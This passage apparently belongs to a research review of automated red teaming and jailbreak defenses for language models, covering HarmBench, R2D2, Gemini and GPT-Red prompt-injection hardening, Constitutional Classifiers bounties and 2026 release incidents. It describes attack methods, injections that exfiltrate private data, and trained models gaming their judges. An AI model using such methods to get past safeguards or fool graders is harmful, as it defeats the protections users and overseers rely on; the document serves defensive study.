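Some systems only give the generator the scores, and it revises its attempts in response. Others use reinforcement learning to change the generator's weights, making inputs like those that scored above average more likely. Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning for this purpose in 2022, with a toxic-text classifier as the judge.

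If training rewards the generator only for success, it does not push the generator to find a different attack once one works. Some researchers therefore also reward variety. In 2024, for example, Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded attacks that differed from earlier attempts.

Developers can use successful attacks to train the target model in several ways. They can pair each attack with a safe response and train the target to imitate it, train the target to prefer a safe response over an unsafe one, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for resisting attacks. All of these methods also need some harmless tasks in the training data to limit over-refusal. Developers can also alternate between training the attack generator and the target, so that each trains against an improving opponent.

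### HarmBench

By early 2024 researchers had many automated attacks but no common way to compare them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test setups in earlier papers. Even changing the maximum length of a model's answers could shift the measured success rate by up to 30%.

Their benchmark fixed that length and used 510 harmful requests, 110 of which included an image. They ran 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models. A fine-tuned language model judged most of the answers and counted an attack as successful if the target model did what the request asked or clearly tried to. Faulty code still counted, because the test was meant to measure the model's safeguards and not its skill. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, a program checked whether the text appeared in the answer.

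Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. AutoDAN, which evolves new jailbreaks from ones that people wrote, succeeded 66.0% of the time against Vicuna-7B but only 0.5% against Llama-2-7B. GCG, the gradient-based search, succeeded 32.5% of the time against the same Llama model. A developer who tested that model only with AutoDAN would have thought it almost perfectly safe. Larger models in the same family were no more robust than smaller ones, but robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

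### Training against one automated attack

Mazeika and colleagues also built a defense called R2D2, which trains a model against GCG. A single GCG attack took about 20 minutes to generate, too long to start afresh at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves eight of them a little at each step. It then updates the model to reduce the loss

$$L=-\log\bigl(1-p(t\mid x)\bigr)-\log p(r\mid x)+L_{\text{chat}} .$$

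Here x is an attack, t is the harmful text the attack tries to produce, r is a fixed refusal, and p is the probability the model gives to t and r. The first term falls as the harmful text becomes less likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The last term is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. R2D2 restarts a fifth of the attacks every 50 steps to keep the pool varied.

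The table compares attack success rates for R2D2, Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B. Zephyr-7B was built from the same base model as R2D2 but without safety training. Meta trained Llama-2-7B over several rounds of red teaming by people.

| Attack | Zephyr-7B (%) | R2D2 (%) | Llama-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used to train R2D2) | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoPrompt (also uses gradients) | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
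| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| Stochastic few-shot (a language model writes the attacks) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites requests) | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP, with attacks developed on another model | 69.3 | 54.3 | 7.8 |
| TAP (a language model explores many rewrites) | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

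This is the closest language-model parallel to training an image classifier on a single norm, and the results are similar. Protection was very strong against the training attack and similar searches, but weak against attacks written in fluent language. The gap was even wider on the benchmark's 200 standard requests, where GCG never succeeded and TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

This weakness is hard to see in R2D2's average attack success rate, which was about 19% over all 16 text methods, the third lowest among the open models. But an attacker who chose TAP would have succeeded almost as often against R2D2 as against Zephyr. Llama-2-7B was worse than R2D2 against GCG, but its worst-case attack success rate was much lower, at 32.5%. The comparison shows that a record result against one automated attack is a poor guide to overall safety. It doesn't prove that human red teaming teaches a model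 more than automated red teaming does, because Meta's safety training differed in many other ways.

R2D2 reduced success rates for human-written jailbreaks, which it had not trained on. Some of this improvement probably came from simply learning to refuse harmful requests. Zephyr complied with about 65% of plainly worded harmful requests, and R2D2 with 14.2%. Training an already cautious model against GCG might help less.

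Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a model may need to train on several dissimilar attacks before its robustness generalizes. Large developers have since tried this with far more computing power.

### Hardening Gemini

The strongest argument for automated red teaming is that it can test a model repeatedly as it changes. Google DeepMind used it against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while working for a user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that people found the first successful injections in Google's tests by hand, but writing attacks by hand was too slow to keep up with new versions of the model. An automated search could produce a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

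Google ran three automated searches for attacks against Gemini 2.0, then used the results as examples for generating thousands more. For each successful attack, Google generated a response that ignored the injected instructions and completed the user's task. It trained Gemini 2.5 on these responses and also used reinforcement learning. The table shows how often injections got the model to send a passport number to the attacker after this training. Training included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

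| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 (%) | Email, Gemini 2.5 (%) | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 (%) | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, and the model still scored well on a public leaderboard for general quality. Beam Search, which adds random-looking text, almost stopped working, but an attacker who used TAP through the calendar still succeeded nearly every time. Shi and colleagues thought Gemini 2.5's greater general ability might partly explain why natural-language attacks remained effective, because they had found that models better at following instructions can be easier to attack.

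The training attacks came from the same three search methods, so the calendar results show how well protection carries over to a new tool rather than to a new type of attack. Protection did not carry over to TAP, even though this kind of generalization is easier.

The Gemini team also replayed 1,799 injections that it had developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues warned that this result alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was, because the attacks could not adapt to the new model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in 12 published defenses, which did much worse against adaptive attackers than in their original tests.

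Training had not helped Gemini 2.5 resist TAP's attacks through the calendar, which succeeded 94.6% of the time. When the developers also put a warning in the model's input not to reveal private information, the rate fell to 6.2%. The warning alone had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information with people they trust.

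### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI went further by using reinforcement learning to train the attacker itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this attacker, which targets Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, see how the agent reasons and acts, and revise the injection before submitting it. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI published no success rates with the announcement and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

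The largest effort of this kind is GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They argued that earlier collections of attacks from people, language models and real incidents were too small, so models learned the particular patterns in them. They trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red when a valid attack succeeded and the defenders when they resisted and finished their original tasks. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training.

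Wallace and colleagues tested the result in several ways:

- GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public contest that neither model had trained on. Fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded.
- They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works on software by itself. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89% in the best case.
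- On attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors.
- They replayed the injections that people had written for the 2025 contest. None succeeded, apart from one that the automatic judge had wrongly counted as a success.

These are the best results so far for automated red teaming as a defense, and they cover a much wider range of tasks than R2D2's did. But GPT-Red or an earlier version of it generated both the training attacks and the attacks in most of these tests. The figure of under 4% is therefore more comparable to R2D2's result against GCG than to its result against TAP. It shows that GPT-5.6 resists a powerful and familiar attacker in new scenarios.

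The contest injections are a more independent test because people wrote them, but they were written for older models and could not be adapted to GPT-5.6. Gemini 2.5 looked much safer against old attacks than against new ones. A stronger test would use an equally capable attacker that OpenAI had developed separately, or give skilled people time to attack GPT-5.6 directly.

### How varied the attacks are

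How much a defender can learn from the loop depends on how varied the attacks are. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders in alternation and found that the attackers tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. They warned that this could leave the defender weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Two recent techniques meant to prevent this narrowing did not solve the problem.

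Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing in three training runs. A program converts each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine distance between two lists is small when the attacks are similar. Let d_b be the average distance between all pairs of attacks written for goal b. The share of variety that the attacker keeps is then

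$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})} .$$

In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the attacker kept 60% of its variety. At the final check of the three runs, which used a fresh set of attacks, the attackers had lost between 37% and 39% of their variety. Over the same training, the share of goals they achieved on the first attempt against the original defender rose steadily from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the loss.

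Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven families, such as role play and claims of authority. Stories and hypothetical scenarios made up 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end. In one run they reached 79%, while another run finished with a more even mix of families.

Some of the measured loss of variety came from attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to score as more alike. When attacks of similar length were compared, the loss fell to about 30%. Tava also ended the runs early, after seeing variety fall, which may have made the decline look more certain than it was. The attackers were rewarded only for success, so the experiment does not show how well a reward for variety would have worked.

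The tradeoff between success and variety in training isn't always so direct. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers, but that among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks.

The result also depends on which attacks researchers compare. Tava compared attacks written for the same goal, while *OpenRT* (2026) compared attacks written for different requests and gave three methods near-zero variety scores because their text barely changed. One of the three, Rainbow Teaming, was designed to search for variety. *OpenRT* also found no consistent link between variety and success. One method with a low variety score of 0.174 succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, and a method with a high score succeeded only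 11% of the time. A defender may therefore learn little about other attacks from a narrow attack, even a very effective one.

Attackers trained against one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. To encourage variety, Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses, so the attacker had to find attacks that worked on each. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against others. This is good evidence that the attacker was adapting, though the judgment that GPT-Red's attacks were highly varied came from reading examples.

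### Whether the search finds new types

Measures of variety can't show that an attack is new, because a generator can score well by rewording a known attack in many ways, and a new attack may use familiar words. Tava's seven families have a related limitation. The program assigned each successful attack to the nearest family, or to "other" if none was close enough. No successful attack ended up in "other", so either the attackers found nothing new or the families were too broad to reveal it.

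Better evidence comes from comparing the attacks with what people already knew. OpenAI reported that the Atlas attacker used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. Wallace and colleagues said the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning were new when GPT-Red found them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently discovered the same kind of attack and published it in March 2026.

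Automated systems can therefore find attacks that their developers did not supply. The novelty of these attacks is debatable, since imitating a model's reasoning can be seen as a variation on impersonating a source the model trusts. But GPT-5.1 resisted only about 5% of them, so it was clearly useful to find them before an outsider did.

New attacks can be useful even when they are weaker than old ones. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), automatically discovered attacks succeeded less often than established ones, the best of which succeeded about 60% of the time. Adding them to the established attacks still improved the system's overall results.

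The developers' choices still limit the search. In GPT-Red's training, they chose the tasks, the attacker's goals and the part of the input the attacker could change, usually a single tool response or a small set of files. GPT-Red had great freedom within those limits, but it could not discover that another part of the system was easier to attack. Wallace and colleagues said it had also trained less on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. The limited training on multi-turn attacks is a significant gap because they worked best against circuit breakers.

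### What the judge can miss

A judge can usually tell whether an agent sent a password to the wrong address, because a program can check the recipient and the contents. It is much harder to decide whether a long answer gives someone dangerous help. The judge's errors matter more in a training loop than in a single test, because the models learn to exploit them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had to keep both attackers and defenders from exploiting the scoring. They gave no reward to attackers whose output looked like an answer to the harmful request instead of an attempt to get one from the target, or to defenders that switched to another alphabet when replying to an English request, which could cause the judge to score the reply incorrectly. In OpenAI's experiments, attackers exploited ambiguous rules, so the checking program recorded a violation where a person might not have seen one.

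These errors are fairly easy to find because someone can read the attacks marked as successful. Harm that the judge misses is harder to find because the loop records the attack as a failure. For example, if the judge only checks whether private data leaves the system, an attack that gets the agent to give the user bad advice gets no reward. The generator then learns to avoid that attack, and the defender never trains on it.

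Nasr and colleagues warned that automated judges can be unreliable because they are models that an attacker can fool, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. Checking failed attacks by hand would take far longer because there are usually many more of them. Developers could still have people read a random sample of the failures, particularly the ones that look least like known attacks.

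### People and programs

Automated testers have beaten human testers in some comparisons and lost in others. For *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), the security company Dreadnode analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on its public challenge platform. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand. But on some challenges that needed creative reasoning, users who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

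The 22-point gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write a program may have been more skilled to begin with. Mulla and colleagues also classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which makes it hard to separate the effect of automation from that of persistence. The "automated" group also includes people who worked partly by hand, so the study is better evidence that programs help people than that programs can replace them.

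Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that people outperformed automated search. On a selected set of defenses and scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a human red-teaming contest together succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part, so a single expert would probably have done less well. But the combined result is the relevant one for a defender whose system anyone on the internet can attack.

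By 2026 the attacking models had improved a great deal. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on the scenarios from the 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. With only one attempt and no special training as an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attacks. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did best of all. Automated attackers may therefore now be better than most people at finding an attack that achieves a given goal in a given setting.

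That comparison used scenarios and attacker goals that the contest had already set. A real attacker can choose both, and people may still have an advantage in making those choices. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that people might find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

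## Tests of deployed systems

When a company lets outsiders attack a defended system, the outsiders choose the attacks, some of which may be new to the company. Held-out attacks in a benchmark only imitate this situation. But the test is uncontrolled, so the company can't be sure how skilled the attackers were, how hard they tried or whether they reported everything they found. Someone who discovers a valuable jailbreak may keep it secret, so an attack may have succeeded even if no one reported it.

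The most detailed public record of tests on deployed systems comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has published two papers on the filters that guard them.

### Turning written rules into filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters for a language model, one that reads requests and one that reads answers. Both filters are themselves language models that Anthropic fine-tuned to recognize harmful content. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the great majority of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. A person without expertise would need correct answers to many questions to build such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is less dangerous.

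The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic turned the rules into training data in four steps.

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category on the list, along with answers.
2. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, rewording them or adding known jailbreak techniques.
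3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks.
4. Developers add a large amount of harmless text and train the filters on the whole collection.

Developers can easily cover a new kind of harm by adding it to the rules and generating new data. It is less clear whether this prepares the filters for a new form of attack, because the jailbreaks in the training data still start from known techniques.

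The output filter has to act before the answer is complete, since users see the text as the model writes it. It therefore gives a score after every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its training loss for an answer of T tokens is

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{text}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y,\,p_t\bigr).$$

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the filter's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small when the estimate is close to y. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and λ is its weight. The filter stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

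### The bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic received 800 applications for its bounty program and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the filters blocked them at least three times. These participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

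Participants had to find a full break, meaning a single method that got the model to answer all ten harmful questions. An answer counted if a grading program scored it at least half as high as an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid out $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports achieved a full break, although nine contained answers to more than six questions. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers. The most successful participant answered only six questions when Sharma and colleagues combined all of that person's reports.

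One report had at first seemed to answer all ten. This was because a software error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the filters, which is fair in a study of filters. But an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed, and tests of the filters alone would have missed the error.

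The bounty result has two other limits. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have released it. Participants also earned their reward once an answer had half as much detail as the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to seek more detailed answers. However, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some of the answers that counted were probably of little use.

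Anthropic then let the public try to jailbreak a later version for a week in February 2025, using eight questions. It reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The effort was similar to the bounty's but the result was different, and it isn't clear why, because both the filters and the participants had changed.

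The improved filters in the 2025 paper are much more practical than the prototype. With rules that cover only chemical weapons, they raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. With the prototype's broader rules, which also cover biological and nuclear weapons, they refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. How often the filters refuse harmless requests therefore depends heavily on how many subjects the rules cover.

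### What each layer adds

Sharma and colleagues also measured the layers of the prototype separately, on a random sample of requests from the bounty. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. An input filter cut this to 2%, and adding the output filter cut it to 0.5%. So the second filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the first had missed. (The rate is low even without any defense, probably because participants had reworded their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were no longer very harmful.)

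Partial protection can be effective when an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a process of several steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which is wrong if one jailbreak works on every question. Defenders therefore have good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

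### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that the output filter could miss harmful answers because it read them without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but required 50% more computation. They then reduced the computation with a two-stage system, in which a small filter reads every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger filter.

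In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. The model has already calculated these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system then combined the two scores with nearly equal weights. Combining them helps because the probe and the filter make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had not been used in training, their scores agreed less with each other than the scores of two ordinary filters did. This supports using layers, since a second layer adds nothing if it fails on the same attacks as the first.

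Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid red teamers. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, and as universal if it got the system to answer all eight that way.

| System | High-risk breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Added computing cost (older system = 100) |
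|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

Four of the breaks in the older system were universal, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one universal break, which took 100 hours to find. In 1,736 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk break in the final version. They found it after 30 hours, and it was not universal.

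The cost clearly fell, but there were too few breaks to rank the systems reliably. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final version is therefore probably stronger than the older system, but a single break is too little evidence to conclude that it is stronger than the two in between. The questions and payments also changed during the series, and the filters guarded different Claude models.

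Cunningham and colleagues compared the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In their own tests, however, the older system's rate was only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests.

Test results for the two-stage system depended heavily on who did the testing. Red teamers in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the program found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

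A jailbreak that gets past a filter may also make the model less capable. Two attacks on the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49.0% in the other. This loss of ability limits the harm an attacker can do, but the gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could preserve more of it, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged.

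### Contests with many attackers

In public contests, many people attack several companies' models at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that tested AI agents against hidden instructions in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

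The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% rate means one success in about 200 attempts, and a persistent attacker can easily make that many.

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which shows that attackers did not run out of successful attacks. This trend doesn't show how many different weaknesses they found, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. Many of the successes may be variations on the same attack, and some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

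The contest was easier than a real attack in some respects. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action to aim for, and most of the models ran with their extended reasoning turned off. But participants had only one turn to influence the agent, so the contest did not test attacks that build up over a conversation.

After a contest, companies can train on its attacks, which are then no longer unforeseen. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the 2025 paper on an earlier challenge on the same platform, described adding participants' attacks to public benchmarks as they came in. The agent contest has since become recurring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a new three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the software that companies use to run them. Testing agents in that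 software could expose failures like the 128-token error, which tests of the model alone can't detect.

### Time needed by government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Jailbreaks are getting harder to find, though. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

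These figures are valuable because they come from outside the companies and measure effort as well as success. But the 40-fold rise covers two models and one kind of harm, and the Institute found that protection varied among companies. Anyone with the necessary skill could also still put in several hours. The Institute's times aren't directly comparable with the 30 hours in Anthropic's bounty, since the testers and the tasks were different.

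### What happened after release in 2026

In June 2026 a jailbreak led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, a leading model, three days after its launch. The model was released with filters for areas such as cybersecurity. When a filter flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The 5% limit is far above the 0.05% in the January paper, though a session can contain many requests. Cybersecurity is also harder to filter, because a defender and an attacker may ask the same question.

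Government and private testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. On June 12 the US government, which had apparently learned of a way around the safeguards, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the model for all customers. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was not yet possible.

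Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who in one case had also got the model to write code that exploited a flaw. Their jailbreak was not universal, so it did not contradict the earlier test results. The episode shows that a narrower jailbreak can matter a great deal if people disagree about how serious it is. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

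Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic reported that a new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure measures protection against an attack Anthropic already knew about. The 19-day absence is not a measure of repair time, because the model could not return until the government lifted its order.

By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Fable 5.1 also lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities was part of what the June jailbreak had achieved, so some of what counted as a break in June may not count in September. Changes like this make it hard to compare numbers of breaks over time.

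Anthropic also defends the model by controlling who can use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to organizations that Anthropic has approved. This lets Anthropic keep strict filters for the public while letting some professional defenders use the model with fewer safeguards, although it depends on approving the right organizations.

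### The November pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing the development of the most powerful models. Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Johnson (2026) quoted the passage about releases in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

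The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific security incident had prompted this delay. The release pause was instead due to the quality of the filters.

The quoted passage contains no figures for the filters or for the standard they missed, so the size of the shortfall is unclear. But it shows that the company with the most published evidence for this kind of filter did not consider its filters good enough for its next models. A filter that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one, because someone who gets past it can do more damage.

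### Whether a higher cost is enough

These results could mean that layered filters and monitoring already protect well enough against unforeseen attacks by making them take more effort. Breaking the defenses now takes more hours, and the newest filters cost little to run and rarely refuse ordinary requests. Real attackers may also have a harder time than bounty participants, who could keep trying after the filters had blocked them, because a company can suspend an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests. Rapid response can also shorten the time for which a successful jailbreak keeps working.

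The other reading is that attacks now take more effort, but a determined attacker can still succeed. Government testers broke every system they examined by the end of 2025, and experts broke the two-stage filters after a large bounty had failed to produce a break. Thirty hours of work may deter someone who is curious, but it is little for a criminal group or a state. If the method then spreads, only the first attacker has to do that work. The time needed may also fall as automated attackers improve, so a figure in human hours can go out of date even if the defense doesn't change.

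The first reading fits harms that build up gradually, and the second fits harms that one or a few good answers can cause. For the cases in between, several observations would help to decide:

- A fixed team could attack each new system with the same budget and the best AI attackers available at the time. The first reading predicts that the time to a universal jailbreak will keep rising, and the second that it will level off or fall.
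- Contest organizers could count distinct weaknesses instead of successful attempts. If new ones became rare after each round of repairs, defenders would be catching up. A steady supply would favor the second reading.
- Companies could report which breaks used a type of attack that was absent from the filters' training data. The present totals mix new types with variations on old ones, so a falling rate of breaks may reflect better protection against familiar attacks only.
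- A company could give trusted testers a working jailbreak without telling its monitoring team, then measure how long the team took to notice and how many harmful answers the testers had obtained by then. This would show whether monitoring limits the damage from attacks that nobody reports, which neither a bounty nor a contest can measure.
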